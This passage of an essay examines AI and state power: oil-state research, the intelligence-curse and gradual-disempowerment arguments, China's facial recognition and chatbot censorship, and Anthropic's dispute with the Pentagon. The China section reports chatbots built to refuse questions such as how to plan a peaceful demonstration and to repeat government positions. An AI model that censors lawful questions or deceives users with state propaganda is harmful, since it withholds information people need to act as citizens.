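Apertus cannot compete with the most powerful models. Its larger version took 6.74 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train, which is below the threshold at which Senator Sanders's bill counts a company as an AI provider. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released two months before Apertus, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 490 million dollars:

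(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (6.74 × 10²⁴) ≈ 74

At the speed of the Apertus run, all of Alps would need about seven years to do as much, with no time left for other science. Companies don't publish what their 2026 models cost, but the newest ones probably cost even more.

A public model can still put some pressure on private companies. It gives customers with simple needs a free alternative, although Chinese models already give them several. More usefully, Switzerland now has dozens of people outside the companies who have trained a large model and can judge the companies' claims. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, credits Apertus with building local expertise and reducing dependence on foreign models without making the country fully independent. Alps still runs on Nvidia's chips, and an American export ban could stop Switzerland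 from replacing them.

A larger country could do much more with the same spending per person. The computing for Apertus cost roughly 2.40 dollars for each of Switzerland's 9 million people. At that rate, the United States would spend about 830 million dollars, more than Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4. Salaries and experiments would add a great deal, but the United States could still afford to build a public model close to the frontier.

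The harder decision would be whether to publish the model's weights. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, releasing the weights would give everyone that help, and nobody could undo the release. If the government kept the weights secret, it could still share access with the courts and the legislature, but citizens could no longer run the model themselves and check what officials had done to it. They would also lose the guarantee that they could keep an older version if a new government changed the model.

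## Oil states and governments that do not need taxpayers

Unlike Apertus, a profitable AI company could bring the state that owned it a large income. No government depends on AI profits yet, but some depend on oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people. Researchers have argued for decades over whether such governments treat their citizens worse, and their findings are probably the best evidence on how AI income might affect the way a government treats its people.

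### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the claim that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A modern state builds schools, roads and courts largely because educated people with secure property produce more for it to tax.

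The next premise is that AI and robots will do most work better and more cheaply than people. States would then raise their money from the companies that make and use AI, and a better-educated population would add little to that revenue. Some human work might survive, since many parents, for example, would still want a person to teach their children. Drago and Laine argue that this demand won't help teachers if nobody has a reason to fund the schools.

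*The Intelligence Curse* assumes that a state which gains nothing by investing in its people will eventually stop doing so. It accepts that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, but expects incentives to win in the long run. Its main evidence is oil states. It also takes an older example from a paper called *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, after which power spread more widely and inequality fell. The example shows that a technology can change who holds power, but not how often or how quickly this happens.

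People could still vote and threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine expect both powers to weaken, because people without money find it hard to make demands, and a state with AI surveillance and cheap drones could find and defeat its opponents. They think AI would weaken a government's reason to serve its people more than oil does. A sensible ruler prepares for an economy without oil because it runs out, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, but AI doesn't run out and keeps improving.

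*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes deliberate ways of controlling a government, such as elections, from the influence people have because the government cannot run without them. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has to educate people and often ends up giving them rights. The paper argues that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for economic reasons, and that this helped bring about democracy two generations later.

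Citizens could lose this influence without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because it was cheaper than officials, or because they feared falling behind other countries. Life might improve for a while, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. People would still vote, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Voters would find it harder to understand or challenge what the government did.

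Drago and Laine therefore expect schools and welfare to get worse, but Kulveit and colleagues think they could get better while people lost control. Studies of health and education in oil states are relevant mostly to Drago and Laine's prediction, and studies of democracy are relevant to both predictions.

Both arguments also assume uninterrupted technological progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of gradual scenarios like these. If AI stopped improving while people were still better at much of the work, most governments would still need taxpayers.

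### How much a government has to lose

A toy example shows why the source of the money matters. Imagine two states that each raise 100 units a year. One raises 85 of them from people's work, and the other raises only 20 that way and 80 from oil. Suppose half of all work stops, perhaps because of an epidemic or a general strike. Their losses are:

0.5 × 85 = 42.5

0.5 × 20 = 10

The government that loses 42.5 units would have to abandon almost half of what it does, so it has a strong reason to keep people healthy, skilled and willing to work. The oil-funded government could get by with some unpleasant cuts.

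The United States looks much like the state that lives on people's work. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income tax supplied about 51 per cent of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 33 per cent, or 84 per cent together. Corporate tax supplied only about 9 per cent. But people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and pensions. Wages make up roughly two thirds of the income that Americans report, so if they also yield about two thirds of the income tax, the share that comes from work is:

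(⅔ × 51) + 33 = 67 per cent

If half of that work stopped, the federal government would lose about a third of its revenue. AI could make the government resemble the oil-funded state if companies replaced their workers and Congress taxed the companies instead. But the government would first run short of money, because it would lose the wage taxes at once and replace them only when it raised taxes on profits or acquired shares.

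Drago and Laine suggest watching for this change in national accounts. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They say the curse is taking hold when revenues look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30 per cent from oil, Saudi Arabia, which gets 75 per cent, or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which gets about a third from mining. But the share alone doesn't predict much about how a government treats its people, since Norway and Congo have nearly the same share and treat their people very differently.

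### Whether oil makes countries less democratic

For a long time, most of the evidence on oil and democracy came from studies of single countries in the Middle East, where almost every government was authoritarian whether or not it had oil. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states around the world between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on conditions five years earlier:

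democracy = a + b₁·oil + b₂·minerals + b₃·log(income) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·(earlier democracy) + year effects

"Oil" means fuel exports as a percentage of the economy, "Islam" is the Muslim share of the population, and "OECD" separates most rich industrial countries from the rest. The year effects account for events that affected every country, such as the end of the Cold War. Ross estimated b₁ at about −0.035. A country whose oil exports equal roughly 45 per cent of its economy, like Kuwait or Nigeria, would score about 1.5 points lower than it would without the oil.

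Oil did more harm in poor countries. In the model, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did no such harm. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers.

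Ross also tested possible reasons why oil had this effect. Adding taxes to the model reduced oil's estimated effect by 17 per cent, whereas the effect should have disappeared if low taxes fully explained it. Adding government spending, which can buy loyalty, reduced it by 7 per cent, and adding military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. These tests are crude, partly because each used a different sample of countries, but they suggest that a government's reduced need for taxpayers explains only a modest part of oil's effect. Any effect of taxes on democracy also faded within two or three years.

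A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in lasting ways that the model leaves out, such as colonial history. Researchers can deal with this by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, he could no longer distinguish the effect of oil from chance.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on such unmeasured differences in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 to follow countries through long periods with and without resource income. Democracy fell as resource income rose in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that resources did not make countries authoritarian.

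Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected to their comparison. Many countries became more democratic after the mid-1970s, including many with oil, but those without oil moved further and faster. An oil state could therefore become more democratic and still be less democratic than it would have been without oil. Measuring oil's effect requires comparing countries that have it with countries that don't, and Haber and Menaldo had mostly looked at countries that have it.

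They also argued that the effect had changed over time. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and began to receive the money themselves. The table gives the percentage chance that a country became democratic in a given year.

| Oil income that counts as a producer | Years | Other countries | Oil producers |
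|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 a person | 1940–1980 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Over $100 a person | 1981–2002 | 3.70 | 1.56 |
| Over $500 a person | 1940–1980 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| Over $500 a person | 1981–2002 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980 oil made almost no difference. Afterwards the gap was large. At the later rates in the second row, the chance of becoming democratic within ten years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0370)¹⁰ ≈ 31 per cent without oil

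1 − (1 − 0.0156)¹⁰ ≈ 15 per cent with oil

These simple comparisons don't account for other differences between countries, so Andersen and Ross also used Haber and Menaldo's controls, including country fixed effects. The estimates were smaller and depended on when they assumed the change had happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984.

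The political scientist Ranjit Lall re-examined the dispute in 2017, using a method that estimates missing figures rather than dropping incomplete records. Like Andersen and Ross, he found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. Latin America is one exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries there were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

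Ross (2015) notes in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that hundreds of studies on the subject have appeared since 2001. According to Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, he concludes from them that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also links oil to more violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

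Oil seems to have much less effect on countries that are already democracies. Andersen and Ross say other research finds no average effect on democracies, and Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, likewise report that windfalls leave a democracy's political system unchanged. Drago and Laine cite a similar result. In a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

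This is encouraging for the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. On this evidence, free income does more to keep a dictator in power than to turn an elected leader into one. But even in democracies with oil, people did nearly all the other work, and none of these studies includes a country whose economy could do without its workers.

### Equatorial Guinea, Norway and Alaska

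Equatorial Guinea is close to the worst case that Drago and Laine imagine. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979. Large oil discoveries in the 1990s made the country rich on average, but most of its people remained poor. In 2004 a U.S. Senate investigation found hundreds of millions of dollars in accounts that the government, its officials and Obiang's family held at a single Washington bank. Obiang still holds elections, and officially won about 95 per cent of the vote in 2022.

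Oman was also an autocracy, and it had about the same resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly above 8,000 dollars a year between 1995 and 2014. But its sultan spent much of the money on public services. According to figures from Eibl and Hertog quoted in The Intelligence Curse, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

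Neither ruler needed taxpayers, so the difference must have another cause. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did early in his reign. Drago and Laine accept this but don't find it reassuring, because a ruler can always go back to repression, and one with good enough surveillance might never face such a threat.

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, with little corruption, reliable courts and a press that watched the government. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on these advantages and conclude that few countries could copy Norway's success.

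Norway also divided control of its oil fund among several institutions. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund and approves each year's withdrawal as part of the budget. The finance ministry formally owns the fund and sets its broad strategy, such as how much to keep in shares. The central bank picks and manages the investments, and a separate council advises it on which companies to avoid for ethical reasons. The fund invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue Norwegian companies or reward friends who own them.

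The spending rule, which dates from 2001, says the government may over time spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. The finance ministry now puts this at 3 per cent a year. At the value Drago and Laine give for the fund, that comes to:

0.03 × $1.7 trillion = $51 billion

This is about 9,000 dollars for each Norwegian, but it pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. Taxpayers still provide most of the rest. The government has therefore never stopped needing them, even though it could have cut their taxes drastically and lived off the fund for years. The rule is only a guideline, which most parties accept, and it lets the government spend more in a recession. It has lasted because Norway already had politicians who would follow it and voters who would put up with it.

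Norway's parliament can loosen even this careful arrangement. The fund owns a little over 1 per cent of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions for a review, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. Parliament debated the suspension in public, which citizens of Equatorial Guinea could not expect from their government, but the prospect of losing the profits from those shares clearly influenced the decision.

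Alaska is closer to what OpenAI and Senator Sanders have in mind, because it pays its residents cash. In 1969 the state sold drilling rights for 900 million dollars and spent most of the money within a few years. In 1976, a year before the main pipeline opened, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from part of the earnings.

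A formula in state law set the amount of the dividend, and for more than thirty years the state paid Alaskans that amount. Then the price of oil fell, leaving the state with a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula had already committed the money. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state's constitution generally forbids the legislature from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, so the dividend must compete each year with schools, prisons and other state spending for money, and the governor can veto it.

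Legislators have since paid roughly what they thought the state could afford, which was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. In 2018 voters elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who promised to restore the full dividend. The legislature refused, because Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and paying the full dividend would have meant bringing the tax back or cutting services severely.

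The constitution protects the permanent fund's principal, which came through the same crisis largely intact. Only an ordinary law protected the dividend, and the government cut it as soon as it needed the money. Sanders's dividend would be no safer, since Congress would decide on it each year. But Alaskans can see what their politicians have taken from them and vote for someone else. They still receive a cheque every autumn, and no governor has been able to keep the fund for his family.

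### People who vote but do not work

Retired people are evidence against the intelligence curse. They do little paid work, yet few groups get more from the government. Social Security and Medicare, the main American pension and health programmes for older people, account for more than a third of federal spending. If governments served only people who earned money for them, they would not spend this much on pensioners.

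The obvious explanation is that older people vote more than younger people. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 or over said they voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. When President George W. Bush proposed moving part of Social Security into private accounts in 2005, his party controlled both chambers of Congress, but the plan never came to a vote.

Drago and Laine's premises allow for this, because they include votes among the reasons governments look after people. Their conclusion therefore depends on AI weakening elections as well as wages. If AI only took people's jobs, politicians would still need votes from the unemployed, just as they need votes from the retired.

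Pensioners do have advantages that unemployed people might lack. Almost everyone has parents and hopes to grow old, and people who have paid into a pension for forty years feel they have earned it. Pensioners are also supported by a larger group of workers, who pay most of the taxes. If most people lived on government payments, the money would have to come from AI companies and their owners, who could spend heavily on politicians to keep their taxes low. But a party that promised to cut most voters' income would find it very hard to win a free election.

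Kuwait is the closest case to a test of how much votes help people who pay almost no tax. Oil provides around nine tenths of the government's revenue, and citizens pay no income tax, but they have elected a parliament since 1963. Its members used to question ministers, force some of them out of office, and demand debt relief and higher public-sector pay. Votes got citizens a share of the money, as they did for the pensioners.

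They could not protect the parliament. Kuwait's hereditary rulers, the emirs, suspended it in 1976 and 1986. In May 2024 the present emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait was never a full democracy, since the emir always chose the prime minister and commanded the army, so this is only weak evidence about countries that elect their leaders. But it does suggest that a parliament may be able to win generous payments and still be unable to defend itself.

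### How AI income might differ from oil income

Oil states have needed people even when they did not need their taxes. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, exports stopped, and the Shah left the country within weeks. A few tens of thousands of workers had more power over the government's income than millions of taxpayers would have had. Rulers also needed soldiers and officials, whom AI might partly replace. In several Gulf states, most citizens with jobs work for the government, and many of these jobs exist mainly to share out the oil money and keep people loyal.

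Defenders of the intelligence curse argument can therefore say that oil states understate the danger, because their rulers still had to keep so many people content. Critics can answer that many Gulf governments employ far more people than they need, which they would not do if they cared only about cutting costs. These governments seem to fund public jobs to avoid unrest, and a government with AI might pay a basic income for the same reason, at least while its citizens were able to cause unrest.

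A rich enough government could also afford to be generous. Paying every American 10,000 dollars a year would cost 3.4 trillion dollars, about two thirds of current federal revenue. If AI doubled that revenue, the same payment would take only a third of it. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine accept that such wealth would reduce the harm, but they point out that greed and rivalry between countries have no natural limit. They also fear that a state that taxed AI companies to pay its citizens would fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. Equatorial Guinea supports their point about greed, since its government could have paid for clinics with a small part of its oil money.

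The speed of the change may matter as much as the size of the income. Norway adopted its spending rule 32 years after finding oil. OpenAI's valuation rose by almost two thirds in seven months of 2026. A valuation is only investors' guess about future profits, and no government has received this money yet, but an elected legislature would struggle to design a fund as quickly as valuations can change.

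Governments may have some time, because political institutions usually change slowly. When Andersen and Ross measured the effect of oil over five years instead of one, it was almost five times as large, so the damage seems to build up gradually. Alaska set up its fund before most of the money arrived, which is the easiest time to do it because nobody depends on the income yet. But Alaska's voters had just watched the state spend $900 million, and a country that waits for a similar lesson about AI may find that the companies have become too powerful to tax.

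### Taxing AI companies instead of owning them

Drago and Laine expect governments to get their AI income mainly by taxing companies. If a government taxes profits at a rate t and owns a fraction s of a company, its total claim on the company's profits is:

t + (1 − t)·s

With the present American tax rate of 21 per cent and half of the shares, which is what Sanders proposes, this would be:

0.21 + (0.79 × 0.5) = 60.5 per cent

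A tax of 60.5 per cent on private AI companies would give the government the same claim, and the government would need workers just as little. It would also get the money sooner, because companies can put off paying dividends but not taxes. Norway taxes profits from oil production at 78 per cent, so such rates are possible.

The best evidence that state ownership makes things worse is that oil began to hinder democracy around the time governments nationalised it. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that nationalisation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Rulers could also use a national oil company to favour supporters and hide what they were doing. In a 2010 study that Andersen and Ross mention, Jones Luong and Weinthal go further, arguing that oil is harmful only where the state dominates the industry.

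But governments gained both money and control in the 1970s, while the price of oil rose steeply, so the timing alone can't show which of these helped dictators survive. Andersen and Ross suspect that the new income was decisive, but say they cannot prove it. State ownership also doesn't always go with bad government. During most of Equatorial Guinea's boom, foreign companies such as ExxonMobil pumped the oil and paid the government its share. Norway owns two thirds of its largest oil company, Equinor, and is far better governed than Equatorial Guinea.

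Private AI companies could still bargain with the government over their taxes, but in their own interest. They would want courts that enforce contracts and protect property, which might help other people too. They would have little reason to ask for good schools if they no longer hired the graduates, and they would probably oppose a generous basic income if they had to pay for it.

The danger of ownership seems to come more from the control it brings than from the income. A government that runs an AI company can decide what the company's models do, whom it employs and what the public finds out. A government with only a passive stake would have little of this control, and income from the stake would affect its need for workers no more than the same amount in taxes would.

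A spending rule like Norway's could apply to AI income from either source. A government could save most of that income and pay for schools, hospitals and the police mainly out of ordinary taxes, so it would still have a reason to care whether people were healthy and employed. This would work only while people earned enough to tax. If AI took most of their jobs, ordinary taxes would no longer cover these services, and the government would have to drop the rule or cut the services.

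## China: facial recognition and the policing of protest

Rulers of oil states could do without taxpayers, but they still needed police and informers to deal with protest. In China, machines already do some of that work. Chinese police have bought enough facial recognition software for researchers to measure some effects of automated state power, meaning surveillance, administration or force that machines carry out in place of officials, police or soldiers.

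The best measurements come from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The four economists tested whether unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases then reduce unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that make the software.

### From a protest to a police contract

The economists tracked China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, public demands and threats (to boycott something, for example) between 2014 and 2020. To measure purchases, they searched almost 3 million government contracts for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. About 28,000 of the contracts were with the police or other security agencies.

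When a prefecture had more unrest in one quarter, its security agencies signed more contracts in the next. The economists measured this in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity usually varies. One standard deviation more unrest went with 0.20 standard deviations more contracts. In this data, a standard deviation is 18.5 events or about 3.5 contracts:

0.20 × 3.5 ≈ 0.7 contracts

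Each quarter, the average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents of unrest and signed 1.7 contracts, so even a lot of unrest produced less than one extra contract.

This pattern could still be a coincidence, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. The economists therefore used the weather to find unrest that had nothing to do with the police's plans. Local weather can affect whether protests elsewhere in China spread to a prefecture, though it makes no difference on most days, when nobody there is ready to protest. The economists used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with unrest elsewhere. One of these predictors was thunder on a day of protests in other places.

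Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more contracts, about 1.2 or 1.3 for each standard deviation of unrest. Bad weather might also affect police budgets directly, for example by damaging the local economy, but the result stayed the same when the economists allowed for local income and government revenue. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest and much more in the quarter after it, which also fits the view that unrest led to the purchases.

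Police in these prefectures bought more surveillance cameras too. A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that software can help a government control the public with fewer people, although the figures cover only new recruits, not the whole force.

### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

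Simply comparing prefectures with more and less software would be misleading, because unrest is one of the reasons they bought it. The economists instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where the police already had more software. Their model, leaving out the controls, was:

unrest = a·software + b·weather + c·(weather × software)

"Weather" is the unrest that local conditions predict, and "software" is everything the security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. They estimated b at 0.918 and c at −0.227. In a prefecture with an average amount of software, the effect of the weather was 0.918. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more, it was:

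0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691

This is a reduction of a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have added 20 events would add about 15. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both software and cameras. Cameras alone did not noticeably reduce unrest, presumably because someone still had to identify the people in the pictures.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. The estimated reduction is a quarter, but the margin of error runs from roughly zero to a half. Only the weather is random, so prefectures that bought more software may have differed in other ways. The economists ruled out some of these differences. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that having a more modern local government doesn't explain the result. Accounting for police hiring also left the estimate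 almost unchanged.

The study also can't show how the software worked. Police may have arrested organisers early, or people may have stayed at home out of fear. The police may also have become better at keeping protests out of the news, though the economists point out that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest. Protests that depend on the weather probably have the least determined participants, so the software might do less against a committed movement. Beraja and his co-authors don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

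### What the suppliers gained

A company that won its first security contract after a period of unrest produced about 10 (49 per cent) more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. The contracts brought in money and probably useful data. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

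Companies with police contracts also produced about 10 more products than companies whose first contracts, in places with similar levels of unrest, were with other public bodies. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for company size and contract value, the gap fell to about four and was no longer clearly different from zero. They think this adjustment goes too far, because a valuable contract is one of the ways the police help a company. The companies with police contracts were also about three times as likely to start exporting, though very few did. Most of the new products were modest inventions rather than breakthroughs, but the increase was about the same when the economists left out minor updates.

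Governments usually pay for repression with money they could have spent more productively. In China, some of this spending seems to have helped build a facial recognition industry, and the police could then buy its improved products. A government in this position has less economic reason to relax its control.

### The protests of November 2022

In November 2022 thousands of people in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities protested against strict Covid lockdowns (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Many held up blank sheets of paper, and some denounced the Communist Party. China already had hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras by most outside estimates, but they did not prevent the protests.

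The cameras were more useful to the police after the protests. Channels TV (2022) quotes Wang Shengsheng, a lawyer who gave protesters free advice. She thought police in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou had used "very high-tech methods", while those in other cities had relied on camera footage and facial recognition. Beijing's police may have used location data from phones. According to a *New York Times* report in Deccan Herald, the police usually made the people they traced promise not to protest again, and many could not work out how the police had found them.

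Others were punished much more severely. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China’s ‘White Paper’ Protests* (2025) describes Chen Pinlin, who filmed the protests on his phone. In January 2025 a court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

These protests are consistent with the *AI-tocracy* estimate. If software weakens the response to a given provocation by a quarter, most of the response remains, and months of lockdown are a far greater provocation than a change in the weather. The *New York Times* also reported that the surveillance system had seemed remote to many Chinese people, and cameras can't deter people who don't think about them. Protesters whom the police visited will presumably think about them next time, but nobody can count the protests that people decide not to join.

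In early December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The virus was already spreading fast and the lockdowns were hurting the economy, so the protests may not have been the main reason. Still, good surveillance had not made the government indifferent to public anger. It gave the protesters much of what they wanted while its police were tracking them down.

### What chatbots may say

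The data in *AI-tocracy* ends before the first popular chatbots appeared. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, describes how China regulates public chatbots. They must follow "core socialist values" and must not encourage subversion or harm the national image. Developers must pass a government security assessment before they release a model.

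A national standard issued in 2025 sets numerical requirements based on these principles. Developers must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "undesirable". They must also keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on forbidden subjects but fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless ones, since a chatbot that refused everything would be useless to the economy. Developers are also supposed to suspend users who keep asking forbidden questions. A set of test questions published alongside the rules lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

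The institute's researchers showed AI models politically sensitive photographs, including one of a rally against China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. When they asked about the rally in Chinese, the answer from Alibaba's Qwen included little about the picture and repeated the government's position. Its answer in English mentioned international concern about surveillance and restrictions on religion. American models also sometimes gave limited answers. For example, ChatGPT would not identify China's former president Hu Jintao, probably because of OpenAI's privacy rules.

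Facial recognition helps the police find people who have already protested. A censored chatbot could stop some people from protesting in the first place, because they may never learn about earlier protests or how to organise one.

### Censors, prosecutors and exaggeration

Software now does much of the online censorship in China, but human censors are still needed. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that employers wanted people with "political acumen" who could recognise jokes, coded language and subjects that might soon become sensitive. More than 3,000 recruitment companies supply such workers.

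Police are also adopting language models. Many local forces announced in 2025 that they had connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their systems, for tasks such as analysing suspects' movements and deciding where to send officers. One town in Shanghai ordered a platform that would detect crowds on camera and raise an alarm.

China's highest court told all courts in 2022 to develop AI systems by 2025, but said that AI would never make rulings. Shanghai's prosecutors have a system that reviews evidence and recommends sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison has to explain why and submit a form for approval. Defence lawyers see the recommendation but not the data or the method behind it.

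This system shows how AI could weaken the protection people get from their government's need for obedient officials, even if it replaces none of those officials. A prosecutor who thinks a case against a protester is unjust can still recommend leniency, but his superiors will know, and he may decide it isn't worth the trouble.

How well any of this works is uncertain. Ryan and his co-authors warn that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate, and they did not check most of the claims in detail. Such exaggeration has happened before. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) cites reports that the police's smart glasses could identify only someone who stood still for several seconds, and that people, not software, had picked out the jaywalkers whose faces appeared on public billboards. The technology has improved since then, but a county police force that announces it has "integrated" DeepSeek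 may have done little more than install a chatbot. No study comparable to *AI-tocracy* has examined language models and dissent.

### Buying and regulating instead of owning

The Chinese state did not have to own the AI companies to get these powers. Some suppliers have state owners. For example, a state-owned electronics group controls the camera maker Hikvision. But many are private, including Baidu, which built the Shanghai town's platform. In the *AI-tocracy* data, 1,095 companies won at least one security contract.

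China created its censorship industry mainly through regulation. The law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so they need tools to find and remove forbidden material. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance developed such tools and now sell them to smaller companies. Ryan and his co-authors describe the state as both the "regulator" and a "client" of this industry. The state pays for development more directly where there is little profit, as with models that monitor speech in Uyghur and Tibetan.

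David Sacks warned that nationalising American AI companies could lead to a "central government AI". China has acquired many of the powers he fears through something closer to soft nationalisation, occasionally taking a golden share in a company. In 2021, for example, a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board.

Private ownership therefore gives citizens little protection if companies can't refuse the government. A Chinese company that turned down police work would have no independent court to turn to, and a competitor would probably take the contract. Ownership matters more in the United States, where a company can refuse some government work and sue if officials punish it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The managers of a state-owned company would find this much harder, because the government could replace them.

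### Countries with courts and elections

Parts of the Chinese pattern could easily appear in a democracy. An elected mayor might buy surveillance software after a riot, especially if it cost less than hiring more officers. Beraja and his co-authors point out that democracies have also supported new technology through security spending, as the American military did with the internet.

The effect on protest may not carry over so easily to other countries. Facial recognition only identifies who was there, and how much it deters protest depends on what the police can do next. Where courts protect peaceful protest, most people have less to fear from being recognised, although someone with a temporary visa might still stay at home.

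Courts can also limit the technology itself. In 2018 police in South Wales scanned faces at a peaceful protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, one of the protesters, sued. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, partly because their rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. But the court did not ban the technology. The police wrote stricter rules, and British forces now use it far more than they did then.

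Secrecy is a problem in democracies too. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit more crimes, even though the company that made it kept its method secret. That year, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people in Florida and reported that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk much more often than white ones. The company disputed their analysis, but anyone could read both sides. Chinese journalists could hardly publish a similar investigation of the system in Shanghai.

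Elections give people another way to object. San Francisco's elected supervisors banned the city's police from using facial recognition in 2019, and several other American cities followed. But voters don't always want less surveillance. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for violent crimes, after the murder rate rose.

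## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and federal monitoring of speech

An American AI company can refuse government work. Anthropic tested the limits of that freedom in early 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill people without human control. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and from every company that supplies the military. Two courts have since reached different results in the dispute.

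### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By mid-2025 Anthropic had a special version for them called Claude Gov, a top-secret clearance that took 18 months of vetting, and a Pentagon agreement worth up to 200 million dollars over two years. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of it undisputed.

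The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and hack enemy computers. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the contract.

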